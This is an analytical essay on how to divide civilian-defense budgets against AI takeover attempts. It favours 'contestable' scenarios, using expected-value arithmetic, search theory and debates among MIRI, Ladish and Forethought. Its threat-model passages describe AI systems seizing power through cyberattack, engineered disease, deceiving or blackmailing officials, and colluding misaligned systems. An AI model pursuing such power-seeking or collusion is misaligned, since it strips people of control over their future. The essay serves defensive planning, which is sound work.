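# Prioritizing AI defenses for worlds in which defense can still make a difference

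## What counts as a takeover, a civilian defense and a contestable scenario

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without mass death. None has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could. Most people who work on the danger try to build AI systems that will not seek power, or to keep companies from building systems that might. A smaller group plans for the failure of those efforts, studying what hospitals, software firms, grid operators and governments could do to help people withstand a takeover attempt. These planners cannot prepare for everything, and they disagree about which scenarios should get funding. Some of the attempts they imagine would be over before anyone could react, while others would leave time and room to fight back.

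### Takeover and its pathways

Definitions of "takeover" differ. Paul Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, uses the word as shorthand for total human disempowerment. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, reserves it for cases where AI systems actively seize power. This excludes a small group of humans seizing power with AI's help, and a world that simply becomes too complicated for people to steer. Bales also distinguishes several senses of "disempowerment". Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, with food, shelter and company. Under disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization, which is the sense relevant to most of the takeover debate.

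*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, and allows that it could coexist with material prosperity. The distinction matters for defense because a vaccine stockpile helps greatly against a plague but very little against a government that no longer answers to people.

The usual argument for taking AI takeover seriously is roughly as follows. AI systems become more numerous and more capable than humans in many domains, and people embed them in armies and economies. Some of these systems pursue goals. Power, meaning whatever helps with a wide range of objectives (money, computers, energy), is useful for nearly any goal, so many goal-driven systems will try to get it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include respect for people. Bales sets out this argument without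 fully accepting it. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to have extremely strong forms of power, and that the case for this remains speculative.

"Loss of control" is a related but broader term. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to any situation where advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it, whether the AI undermined that control or people passively gave it up.

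The means by which AI systems carry out a takeover is its pathway. In general terms, the main ones are these:

- **Cyberattack.** AI systems break into the computers that run power, finance, communications or weapons, and use them as leverage.
- **Engineered disease.** A pathogen made for the purpose kills or disables enough people to end organized resistance.
- **Military force.** AI systems turn autonomous weapons on their owners, or field new ones that no army can match.
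- **Persuasion and politics.** They win over, deceive or blackmail the people who hold power, until human decisions are human in name only.
- **Economic displacement.** Firms and governments hand over one task after another because machines do it better, and in the end people have no influence left to withdraw.

Economic displacement is a borderline case under the definition, because it may involve no attempt to take over. In a paper quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even an incremental rise in AI ability, without any coordinated power-seeking, could eventually push humans out of the economy and decision making. The other pathways can combine. For example, a cyberattack might prevent health agencies from detecting a disease.

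None of them is a single event, either. Sienicki and Sienicki break a catastrophic pathway into a chain: a hazard with real effects, its spread, failed attempts to intervene, and failed recovery. They argue that each link needs its own explanation. Financial collapse or a regional war does not by itself kill everyone, since people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. People could also interrupt the pathway at any link.

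### Civilian defense and prevention

A civilian defense is a protective measure in society at large, such as pathogen detection, secure software, or backup food and power. Prevention is work that stops a dangerous AI from existing or from wanting to take over, such as alignment research (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) or a halt to training. A rough test is whether the measure would still help if the dangerous system already existed and already wanted control. An air filter would work as well as before, but a halt to training would come too late.

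*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation, an idea close to civilian defense, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Adaptation takes the AI and its spread as given and changes the conditions around them. The paper recommends it because controlling which systems get built becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses along with bad ones. It sorts adaptive measures by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an engineered disease, these could be checks on who can order dangerous genetic material, clean indoor air, and quick vaccines.

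*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers an older scheme for extinction risks of every kind, with three layers of defense: prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to global scale, and resilience keeps it from reaching everyone. Civilian defense against AI falls mostly into response and resilience, but the fit is loose. The paper's "prevention" includes anything that stops a catastrophe at the outset, such as a power grid secured well enough to leave an AI nothing to attack. This report uses "prevention" more narrowly and counts such a grid as a civilian defense.

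*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats backup food as an indirect defense against AI because it makes a drastic response more feasible. To stop an AI that has escaped control, governments might have to shut down the data centers, networks, factories and robots it runs on and, in the worst case, electric power. Such a shutdown could itself kill huge numbers of people by breaking supply chains and disabling medical equipment. Leaders are more likely to order one in time if they know that people can still get food and medicine during a blackout.

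### The same attack in two scenarios

A pathway is the means of attack, while a scenario is the situation in which the attack comes, defined by how fast the attempt is and how large an advantage the AI has. Convergence Analysis, a research group that does scenario planning for AI risk, similarly treats a scenario as a combination of parameters, such as when transformative AI arrives, how fast AI progresses after that and how hard it is to make AI safe.

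How much defenses help against a cyberattack on electric utilities depends on how capable the attacker is. If the attacker is an AI far more capable than any other system on Earth, it could find flaws unknown to defenders in every common control program and strike thousands of utilities in the same hour. Patching every flaw the operators know about would then make no difference. If the AI is only about as good as the tools the defenders use, it might need weeks to get into each network, make mistakes, and set off alarms at some utilities. In that case, patched software, manual switches and spare transformers could decide whether the power stays on. The pathway is the same in both cases, so a planner would learn rather little about where defenses help from a list of pathways ranked by danger.

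The overwhelming case is a fast takeover, an attempt so quick and so far beyond human ability that planners assume existing defenses would change nothing. In a contestable scenario, the attempt is slow or weak enough that preparation can change who prevails. Emergency planners have drawn similar distinctions. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the research group Apollo Research distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Gruetzemacher defines loss of control as cases where regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible", and writes response plans only for the costly cases. These schemes classify cases by how hard recovery would be. Contestability differs slightly because it depends on whether preparation would change the result, which excludes attempts that humans would defeat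 anyway as well as those they could never defeat.

Which scenario the world would be in depends mostly on how long takeoff lasts and how large the leading developer's lead is. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may last years or weeks. Lead is how far ahead in time the most capable developer is of its nearest rival. It matters to defenders because the runner-up's systems are the best help they could get, for example in finding software flaws before an attacker does or in designing a treatment.

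The advantage a lead gives depends on both its length and the pace of progress. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months and that the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader's systems are then 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the runner-up's. With a six-month lead and a doubling every year, that is about 1.4 times, a margin that good preparation might offset. If capability doubles every month instead, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. There is no agreed scale for measuring this gap, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out for their own version of it, so the numbers show only how the gap grows as progress speeds up. That growth explains a remark by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme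 AI risks* pictures AI systems as a country of geniuses who run at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a three-month lead would be equivalent to twenty-five years of human thinking.

A short lead helps defenders only if the runner-up's AI systems side with humans. Christiano expects that misaligned systems may effectively coordinate, so that many fail at once, and the second-best AI would then be another attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three circumstances that also matter: how critical the systems are that an AI works with, what channels it has to the outside world, and what actions its operators have authorized. An AI of modest ability that already runs part of the power grid may not need to break in. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* finds it plausible that an AI that is a near-peer of humanity would attempt a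 takeover before its advantage is overwhelming, contrary to the common view that an AI would wait until it was sure to win.

### Playing to your outs

The case for planning around contestable scenarios can be explained with the idea of an "out". The term comes from card games, where it means a card that would still let a losing player win. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Magic: The Gathering*, gives the example of a player named Craig who was close to defeat. Rather than play to survive a little longer, he used a damage spell called Char on his opponent. This didn't win the game, but it left the opponent weak enough that Craig could win by drawing one particular kind of card. He drew one, a Lightning Helix, and dealt the last three points of damage.

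Suppose thirty cards remain in the deck, and four of them would win the game if the player attacks now. Attacking then has a 4 in 30 chance of winning, or about 13 percent. If careful play would only postpone defeat by a turn, it can't win. So the player acts as though a winning card is coming, while knowing that it probably isn't.

The phrase "play to your outs" entered the AI debate in 2022, in an argument about morale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had published a post on "Death with Dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish (2022) summarized the post as three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; we should maximize the log odds of survival; and the way to do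 that is to adopt a mindset of dying with dignity.

Log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. On that scale, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts for as much as a rise from one third to one half, because the odds double both times. This appeals to someone who expects to lose, because progress too small to notice as a percentage is easy to see in log odds. Using log odds doesn't change the choice of projects, since whatever raises the log odds of survival also raises the chance.

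Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but objected to the third. He found talk of dying demotivating and proposed "playing to your outs" instead, an idea he credited to a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix. He said that "the strategy is identical" and only the mindset differs. He also told readers not to bet on what Yudkowsky had called "comfortable improbabilities", and said that playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time looking for them.

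Commenters on Ladish's post questioned that last point. They argued that nobody can count humanity's outs the way a *Magic* player can count the winning cards in a deck, and that a person who plays to the outs they think of may ruin others they never noticed. Ladish replied that he did not currently know of any outs, only of some things that outs might require.

In his post, he suggested looking for outs in alignment strategies, talented researchers, and governance that buys time or slows a race. These are all closer to prevention, and he didn't mention vaccines or power grids. Applying the phrase to civilian defense requires the further step of treating the contestable scenarios as the outs. Ladish's mindset and Yudkowsky's can then lead to different choices in practice, because this step directs money toward preparing for some futures and away from others.

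### Defensive acceleration and the choice among scenarios

Many of these measures are already part of a program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promoted it in a 2023 essay and reviewed it in Buterin (2025), *d/acc*. The program covers defense against disease, physical attack, cyberattack and false information, and Buterin wants tools that work without trusting any central authority, since that authority can itself be the danger. In his picture of a pandemic in 2042, wastewater monitoring, air filters, pocket virus detectors and openly published vaccine recipes leave the disease with too few people to infect. The objection he found most compelling was that there may not be enough time. Society could build all this in half a century, but human-level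 AI may be three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. Buterin responded by adding ways to slow AI down, first legal liability and then, if that proved too weak, an ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He has also disputed that a superintelligent AI would find it easy to kill humanity, an argument that *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* discusses. Convergence Analysis counts defensive acceleration among three candidate routes to lasting safety, along with a moratorium on AI development and a single well-controlled AI that polices the rest. It doubts that anyone can reliably predict which technologies will favor defense.

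Planners of such a broad program must still decide what to build first, and for which kind of takeover attempt. One approach is to weight each scenario by its probability multiplied by how much defensive work would change the outcome. This directs funding to contestable scenarios even if a fast takeover is more likely. Critics reply that defenders should work on the most likely failures, because a rule that lets them set aside the hard cases gives them an excuse to neglect the main danger. Others, including Gruetzemacher, argue that the line between hopeless and resistible scenarios is not fixed, and would spend on security and infrastructure that make "impossible" scenarios merely "extremely costly".

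## The case for weighting defenses by the difference they make

A planner who accepts that some takeover attempts can't be resisted still has to divide a budget. The simplest rule is to weight by likelihood, giving each scenario effort in proportion to its probability. Weighting by difference made also takes into account how much the effort would change the outcome, so it favors contestable scenarios.

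### The premises and the formula

The argument has seven premises. "Survival" here means that humans keep control of their future, so a world of comfortable but powerless people doesn't count as survival.

1. Money, people and time for civilian defense are scarce, so work on one scenario leaves less for the others.
2. The purpose of the work is to raise the overall chance of survival.
3. That overall chance is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the chance of survival in it.
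4. The value of a measure is therefore the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's probability times the measure's marginal effect on survival there.
5. In a fast takeover, civilian defenses have a marginal effect of zero or close to it.
6. In a contestable scenario, their marginal effect is substantial.
7. Contestable scenarios are probable enough that probability times effect comes out higher there than in a fast takeover.

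It follows that the next unit of civilian defense should go to contestable scenarios. As a formula, premise 4 is

*V*(*m*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × Δ(*m*, *s*)

where *V*(*m*) is the value of measure *m*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s*, and Δ(*m*, *s*) is the number of percentage points the measure adds to the chance of survival in that scenario. The Σ means adding up over all scenarios.

A scenario in which a defense does nothing adds nothing to that defense's expected value, however probable the scenario is, because its probability is multiplied by zero. A planner can therefore regard a fast takeover as the most likely way for humanity to lose and still spend nothing on civilian defenses against it, if those defenses would make no difference.

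Premises 1 to 4 mostly set up the calculation. Someone who wants the highest chance of survival will find little to reject in them except the simplifying assumption that the probabilities stay fixed, since some kinds of work would change them. Premises 5 to 7 are claims about the world and are much easier to dispute. For example, critics doubt that the effect in premise 5 is ever zero.

Planners can also set aside the safest scenarios. If no AI ever attempts a takeover, humans survive the danger with or without new defenses. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about alignment research, makes a similar argument about the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In worlds where this method works for AI, the essay argues, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should focus on worlds where it fails. This advice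 rests on the same formula as the advice to defensive planners, although it directs researchers toward harder worlds rather than easier ones. Together, they direct effort toward scenarios between the two extremes, where the outcome is still open.

### Why a more dangerous pathway can earn less defense

Suppose that pathway P carries 30 percent of all takeover risk and pathway Q carries 10 percent. A planner who weights by likelihood spends three times as much on P as on Q. But suppose also that only a tenth of the risk from P is contestable, because most attempts by that route would be overwhelming, while six tenths of the risk from Q is contestable. The contestable risk is then 3 percentage points for P and 6 for Q, so a planner who weights by contestable risk spends twice as much on Q as on P.

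The result depends on the contestable shares, which are harder to estimate than they seem. If only a quarter of Q's risk were contestable, Q's contestable risk would fall to 2.5 points and P would become the priority. The example also assumes that a given sum removes the same proportion of contestable risk from P as from Q. If a million dollars removed a third of the contestable risk from P but only a tenth of that from Q, it would save 1 point on P and 0.6 on Q, so spending it on P would be better. The formula therefore requires an estimate of how much contestable risk the next dollar would remove, as well as how much defenders could reach in principle.

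### Three scenarios and two measures

The example below applies the full formula. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Scenario | Probability | Survival now | Measure A adds | Measure B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | 60% | 2% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Contestable attempt | 25% | 50% | 8 points | 1 point |
| No attempt | 15% | 100% | 0 points | 0 points |
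| **Overall** | 100% | 28.7% | 2.0 points | 0.85 points |

Without either measure, the overall chance of survival is 28.7 percent, of which 1.2 points come from fast takeovers that humanity survives, 12.5 from contestable attempts, and 15 from worlds with no attempt. Measure A might be a stock of spare grid transformers, which helps only against an attacker slow enough for repairs to matter. It adds 8 points in contestable attempts, which make up a quarter of cases, so it adds 2.0 points overall. Measure B adds 1 point in both fast and contestable attempts, or 0.85 points overall (0.60 + 0.25). Measure A therefore adds more than twice as much as Measure B, even though it does nothing against fast takeovers, which account for 82 percent of humanity's losses.

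To match A, measure B would have to add about 2.9 points in the fast case while still adding 1 in the contestable case. Survival in a fast takeover would then rise from 2 percent to almost 5 percent. That is a large gain in relative terms, since it more than doubles the chance of beating an opponent far beyond human ability, but it is smaller in percentage points than A's gain in the contestable case. Finding such a measure would justify prioritizing it under the formula.

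A's advantage doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If "no attempt" stays at 15 percent, A is still the better choice as long as the probability of a contestable attempt is above 10.6 percent. At the original probabilities, A wins if it adds more than 3.4 points in the contestable case. Overestimating both the probability of a contestable attempt and A's effect on it could still reverse the ranking. If that probability were 15 percent, for instance, A would need to add more than 5.7 points.

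There is also a limit to how much A and similar measures can improve survival. Even perfect defense in every contestable attempt would add only 12.5 points, raising overall survival to 41.2 percent. The remaining 58.8 points are all in the fast case, where only prevention can help if premise 5 is right. The argument is therefore about how to spend a civilian defense budget. It gives no reason to cut the budget for prevention, and it is consistent with giving prevention most of the money.

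### Why close contests are easier to influence

The 8 points and the 1 point are assumptions, but we have a general reason to expect effort to do more where the outcome is still open. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, illustrates this with a bill before a city council. A campaigner gives the bill even odds of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying them may change the result. But if they will all follow a mayor whose decision is already made but unknown to the campaigner, the campaigner's odds are still even and the lobbying is probably wasted.

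In the paper's model, a unit of effort shifts the log odds of success by a fixed amount, α, whatever the starting point. If the chance of success is *c*, the gain in probability from a small effort is α × *c*(1 − *c*). The gain is largest when *c* is one half and shrinks toward zero as *c* approaches 0 or 1.

In the three-scenario example, *c*(1 − *c*) is 0.25 for a contestable attempt and about 0.02 for a fast takeover. If a measure shifts the log odds equally in both, by enough to raise survival from 50 to 58 percent in the contestable case, it raises survival in the fast case from 2 to about 2.7 percent. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, the gains are 2.0 percentage points from contestable attempts and about 0.4 from fast takeovers. More than four fifths of the benefit comes from contestable attempts, although they are less likely and the calculation no longer assumes that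 defenses are useless against a fast takeover.

Forethought also calculates how uncertainty about which scenario is real affects the expected gain, which is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*) at the average chance of success, minus the variance of that chance across scenarios. If survival were 28.7 percent likely in every scenario, the figure would be 0.205. Because the chances in the example are actually 2, 50 and 100 percent, the variance is 0.130, which reduces the figure by 64 percent to 0.074. Most of what remains comes from the contestable case. Two planners could therefore agree that humanity has a 28.7 percent chance and still disagree by a factor of nearly three about how much good another unit of work would do, because one thinks the outcome is still open and the other thinks it is mostly settled.

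The paper first used this model to study the chance that a surviving humanity goes on to a very good future, then extended it to survival. Its author guesses that uncertainty reduces the value of effort less for survival, because people have better evidence about it. Nuclear near misses, for example, show that survival was never guaranteed. The paper also cautions that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. For civilian defense, α could be zero in a fast takeover, which would strengthen the case for measure A. It could also be unusually large for a measure nobody has thought of yet.

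### The objection that this is only hoping for a slow takeoff

Two people argued about this reasoning in the comments on *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a forum post about how campaigns for AI regulation can backfire. The reasoning also applies to civilian defense.

One commenter supported even imperfect regulation. The commenter saw little that could stop an extremely fast takeoff, short of truly solving alignment or giving up AI development, and giving it up seemed politically impossible. But if takeoff is slow, or smaller disasters give warning, the commenter thought flawed rules would be a better start than none.

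Another commenter objected that people live in one specific world, and that if survival is hard there, they should try to save everyone anyway and not "flinch away and hope for" a slow takeoff.

The first commenter agreed that there is only one world, but replied that nobody knows which one it is. Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 80 percent and a fast one 20 percent. Strategy A works half the time in slow worlds and never in fast ones, while strategy B works 5 percent of the time in either. Strategy A gives a 40 percent chance of survival (0.8 × 0.5), and strategy B gives 5 percent. The commenter would choose A, and admitted that the choice was easier for someone who thinks slow worlds are more likely.

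Strategy A can be the better choice even if slow worlds are less likely than not. If *s* is the probability of a slow world, strategy A succeeds with probability 0.5*s* and strategy B with probability 0.05, so A is better whenever *s* is above 10 percent.

The 80/20 split is therefore a poor test of the two ways of weighting, because a planner who looked only at likelihood would also prepare for slow worlds. The two methods disagree when the probability of a slow world is between 10 and 50 percent. Slow worlds are then less likely than not, but strategy A, which prepares for them, is still the better choice. At 30 percent, for example, a planner who prepared for the likeliest scenario would choose B over A, although A offers a 15 percent chance of survival and B offers 5 percent.

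The objector also doubted that a slow world was likely. They argued that an AI as skilled as the best human hackers but much faster could break into almost everything, and could kill everyone before it improved itself. The other commenter answered that an AI has little reason to kill the people who maintain its power and hardware until it has something to replace them with. They were disagreeing about the value of *s*. If the objector is right, the probability of a slow world could be below 10 percent, but the calculation that made 10 percent the threshold wouldn't change.

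"Hope" does describe a real mistake, planning as though the contestable scenario were certain. In the three-scenario example, a measure C might add 5 points in the contestable case and 2 points in the fast case. A planner who assumes that the attempt will be contestable prefers measure A, because it adds 8 points in that case. With the actual probabilities, C is worth 1.25 + 1.2 = 2.45 points and A is worth 2.0, so C is the better choice. Weighting by difference made avoids the mistake because it multiplies a measure's effect in the fast case by that case's 60 percent probability. This term is zero only for measures that do nothing in a fast takeover.

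The mistake gets worse with repetition. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* described people who keep assuming that they are in a world where their plan might work, and who after a couple of such assumptions are "living in a fantasy world". If three independent assumptions each have a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3 percent. Ladish, who wrote the post, agreed that this was a risk. But he thought any successful plan would probably need several unlikely things to go right, so it was legitimate to pick one and start work on it even if the others looked doubtful. A defensive planner therefore shouldn't drop a measure just because it is unlikely to work, provided that the estimate of its value accounts for every condition it depends on.

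### Diminishing returns

The first dollars spent on a defense usually do the most good. A utility fixes its worst security flaws first, so the hundredth fix matters less than the first. A planner following the formula should therefore fund the best option only until its next dollar does no more good than a dollar spent elsewhere. When the budget is divided this way, probability times marginal effect is equal in every scenario that receives money. A scenario receives nothing only if its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar spent on the others. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the planner would instead spend the whole budget on a single measure.

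It is hard to know how quickly returns diminish on a problem that nobody has solved. In an article from the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a simple model in which each problem has a threshold *D*. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending *D* solves the problem. Since the planner doesn't know *D*, expected success rises smoothly with spending. He proposes treating *D* as equally likely to fall within any doubling of resources, so it is as likely to be between 1 and 2 million dollars as between 10 and 20 million. Expected success then grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling adds the same amount.

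If returns are logarithmic and each scenario needs its own defenses, the best split gives each scenario a budget proportional to its probability times its gain per doubling of spending. The effect of one more dollar is proportional to the gain per doubling divided by the amount already spent, so this split equalizes the expected benefit of another dollar across scenarios. Suppose that each doubling adds 8 points of survival in a contestable attempt and 1 point in a fast takeover. With the probabilities from the three-scenario example, the products are 0.25 × 8 = 2.0 for contestable attempts and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for fast takeovers, which gives them 77 and 23 percent of the budget. Weighting by likelihood alone would give them 29 and 71 percent.

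So the planner still spends nearly a quarter of the money on a scenario in which defenses do one-eighth as much good. Cutting that spending to zero would be justified only if the first dollar spent there did less good than the last dollar spent on contestable attempts. The general argument for weighting defenses by the difference they make supports favoring contestable scenarios, but the stronger position, that civilian defense should ignore fast takeovers altogether, depends on premise 5 being almost exactly true.

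The difference a defense makes also depends on how much other people have spent and will spend on it. Gruetzemacher reports that very little work has gone into managing loss-of-control incidents because people assume they can't be managed. If that is right, planners have neglected contestable scenarios along with hopeless ones, and the first dollars spent on the contestable ones should have an unusually large effect.

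Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on whether to prepare for an early or a late arrival of highly capable AI, gives a reason to expect less from preparing for a late arrival. If AI arrives later, takeoff will probably be slower, and governments and other institutions will have more time to notice the danger and pay for defenses themselves. Spending by today's planners would then partly replace money that others would have spent anyway. This weakens the case most for defenses that governments could put in place quickly once alarmed, and least for those that take many years to build.

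### The same rule in the search for lost objects

People who search for lost objects face a similar problem. When the submarine *Scorpion* disappeared in the Atlantic in 1968, the U.S. Navy divided the search area into squares. For each square, it estimated the probability that the wreck was there and the probability that a search would find it if it was, which depended on the depth of the water. Multiplying the two gave the chance of finding the wreck by searching that square. A Navy ship found the wreck that October, under more than 3,000 meters of water.

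Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives the general rule for an object hidden in one of several boxes. At each step, the searcher should open the box with the highest value of

*p* × *q* / *t*

where *p* is the current probability that the object is in the box, *q* is the chance of noticing it if it is there, and *t* is the time a look takes. After a failed look, *p* falls for that box and rises for the others. David Blackwell and, independently, a researcher named Black proved in the 1960s that this minimizes the expected search time. Black's proof draws each look as a triangle whose slope is the chance of success per unit of time, and shows that the steepest triangles should come first.

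This search problem closely resembles the choice of defenses. The chance that the object is in a box corresponds to a scenario's probability, the chance of noticing it there to a measure's effect, and the time a look takes to the measure's cost. Searchers never open a box where they could not notice the object. If looking in the right box always reveals the object and every look takes equally long, the rule reduces to opening the most probable box first. Weighting by likelihood is therefore correct in the special case where effort works equally well in every scenario.

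Suppose a wreck has an 80 percent chance of being in deep water, where a day's search would find it 5 percent of the time, and a 20 percent chance of being in shallow water, where a day's search would find it half the time. The first day has a 10 percent chance of success in shallow water and a 4 percent chance in deep water, so the searchers start in the shallows. After two failures there, the deep water becomes the better bet, and they spend ten days on it before returning to the shallows for a third look. They search the less likely place first but spend most of their time in the likelier one. A defense budget with diminishing returns works the same way. Since the best spending on contestable scenarios comes first, a small budget should concentrate on them more heavily than a large one.

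Unlike searchers, who learn from each failure, planners get no second attempt after a takeover. They have to estimate a measure's effect from exercises, minor incidents and guesswork, so their version of *q* is much less certain than a figure for how well sonar works at a given depth.

Another difference is that whoever is behind a takeover attempt can try to evade a search, while a wreck can't. Lidbetter studies a search of boxes in which an opponent hides the object. The hider would naturally favor boxes that are slow or difficult to search, so that the searcher's first look is equally unpromising everywhere. With the detection chances from the wreck example, the hider would choose deep water 91 percent of the time. If there were a box the searcher never opened, the hider could always avoid detection by using it.

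An AI that studied human defenses before attacking would have a reason to use whichever pathway people had left undefended. If planners moved all their money from P to Q, the risk from P might rise above 30 percent, so some defense on P could be worth keeping even when a calculation with fixed probabilities favors Q. An AI has less control over whether its attempt is fast or contestable, although it may be able to wait for a better moment.

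### Who holds the view

The argument for weighting defenses by the difference they make appears mainly in forum posts and comments, such as the exchange about slow takeoff. In practice, Ladish's advice to play to one's outs and Gruetzemacher's response plans for reversible incidents come close to the same rule.

The nearest thing to a published treatment is Forethought's note on timelines, which the group describes as rough. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought advises planners to consider each world's probability and the expected impact of their work in it, which it calls "leverage". These are the two factors in the formula, but Forethought estimates only leverage and leaves the probabilities to the reader.

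The note concludes that efforts to reduce takeover risk probably have the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Some people argue that early arrival deserves the most effort because takeover is more likely in that case and fewer people are preparing for it. But according to the note, greater danger doesn't automatically mean that work achieves more, since a later arrival gives people time to gather more money and understand the problem better.

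The note adds a third factor, the value of the future after survival. It estimates that this value is 30 to 50 percent higher if arrival comes around 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people end up with most of the power. At the top of that range, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The same factor could affect how civilian defenses rank. Suppose a contestable attempt does so much damage that the future after it is worth only half as much as the future after a failed fast takeover. Measure A from the three-scenario example would then be worth 1.0 and measure B about 0.73, so A would still rank higher, but most of its margin would be gone.

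Leverage also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on an early arrival. For funders, a somewhat later arrival looks like the better focus, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully in a year or two. Much of civilian defense also suits a later arrival. A vaccine plant or a stock of large transformers can take years to build, and until it is finished it makes no difference in any scenario, even a contestable one.

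## The case for working on the likeliest failure

When planners weight disasters by how much difference defense would make, the most probable disaster can end up with little or no civilian defense. Critics see this as a sign of faulty reasoning, and suspect that planners have talked themselves into preparing for the disasters they know how to fight. The best-known warnings of this kind come from people at MIRI, who were writing about alignment research. Alignment researchers face a similar choice between working on the problem as it probably is and working on an easier version that a clever idea might solve. Most of the MIRI arguments also apply to vaccine plants and power grids, with some adaptation.

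### Comfortable assumptions

In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky imagined a reader with a scheme for saving the world. The reader admits that the scheme is probably misguided, but reasons that if it can't work then everyone is dead anyway, so people may as well act as though it will. Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning, arguing that someone who plans around something they believe to be false is planning for an imaginary world that is easier to save than the real one.

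The reader then argues from expected value that we should plan for the worlds where the scheme works, because everything worth having lies in them. This is close to the case for contestable scenarios. Yudkowsky replied that if humanity survives, he expected it to be because of a surprise nobody planned on, exploited by people who had kept working on the real problem. He thought some miracle was much more likely than the particular one someone is hoping for. He also thought that plans in an untested field do far worse than they look. A scheme that seems certain to work might have an even chance in practice, and one that seems 40 percent likely to work has practically none. In his view, desperate schemes also tend to do harm and to take people and money from sounder work.

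His most quantitative complaint was that people don't stop at one improbable assumption. An expected-value argument might justify staking everything on one, but not on several, and in practice people don't keep track of how many they have made.

A defensive planner might assume that the attempt will be slow, that the second-best AI systems will side with humans, and that governments will still work well enough to distribute the stockpiles. If these assumptions are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 2.7 percent. A measure that adds 8 percentage points to the chance of survival when all three hold is therefore worth about 0.2 points. A planner who discounts only for the first assumption would value it at 2.4 points, about eleven times its actual value, and would rank it above both measures in the three-scenario example when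 it belongs below them.

MIRI repeated the warning in a January 2024 strategy statement. It wrote that giving up would be a mistake, as would piling on optimistic assumptions and mentally moving into a better world than the real one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had drawn a practical conclusion in 2022. He wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a great deal in "mainline reality", the future he expected, if it succeeded, and less research that was slightly more likely to succeed but relied on premises he found unrealistic, such as the first powerful AI systems being safe by default.

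Defenders of the formula can answer that using it doesn't require comforting beliefs. The planner in the three-scenario example thinks humanity will probably lose, and assigns a probability to every doubtful condition.

The same formula can support Bensinger's preference. Suppose the expected world has a probability of 70 percent, and a long shot adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival there. A rival project adds 5 points in a more hopeful world with a probability of 20 percent. The long shot is worth 1.4 points overall and the rival 1.0. If the rival added 10 points instead, it would be worth 2.0 and would win. Bensinger said that both kinds of work deserve some effort, but complained that almost the whole field was working on the more hopeful worlds, which is a claim about where the next unit of effort should go. Yudkowsky seems to have allocated his own effort in much the same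 way. He wrote that he had fought hardest when he put humanity's chances near 50 percent, because effort counts for more there, and that he eased off somewhat as the odds got worse.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish argued that it isn't wishful thinking to assume a condition that every successful plan needs. Contestability is only partly such a condition. People who work only on civilian defenses do need the attempt to be contestable, because their work can't change the outcome otherwise. But humanity could also survive because alignment succeeded or because nobody built the dangerous system. A funder who could pay for that work instead has to treat contestability as an assumption, and discount the value of civilian defenses to account for the chance that it's false.

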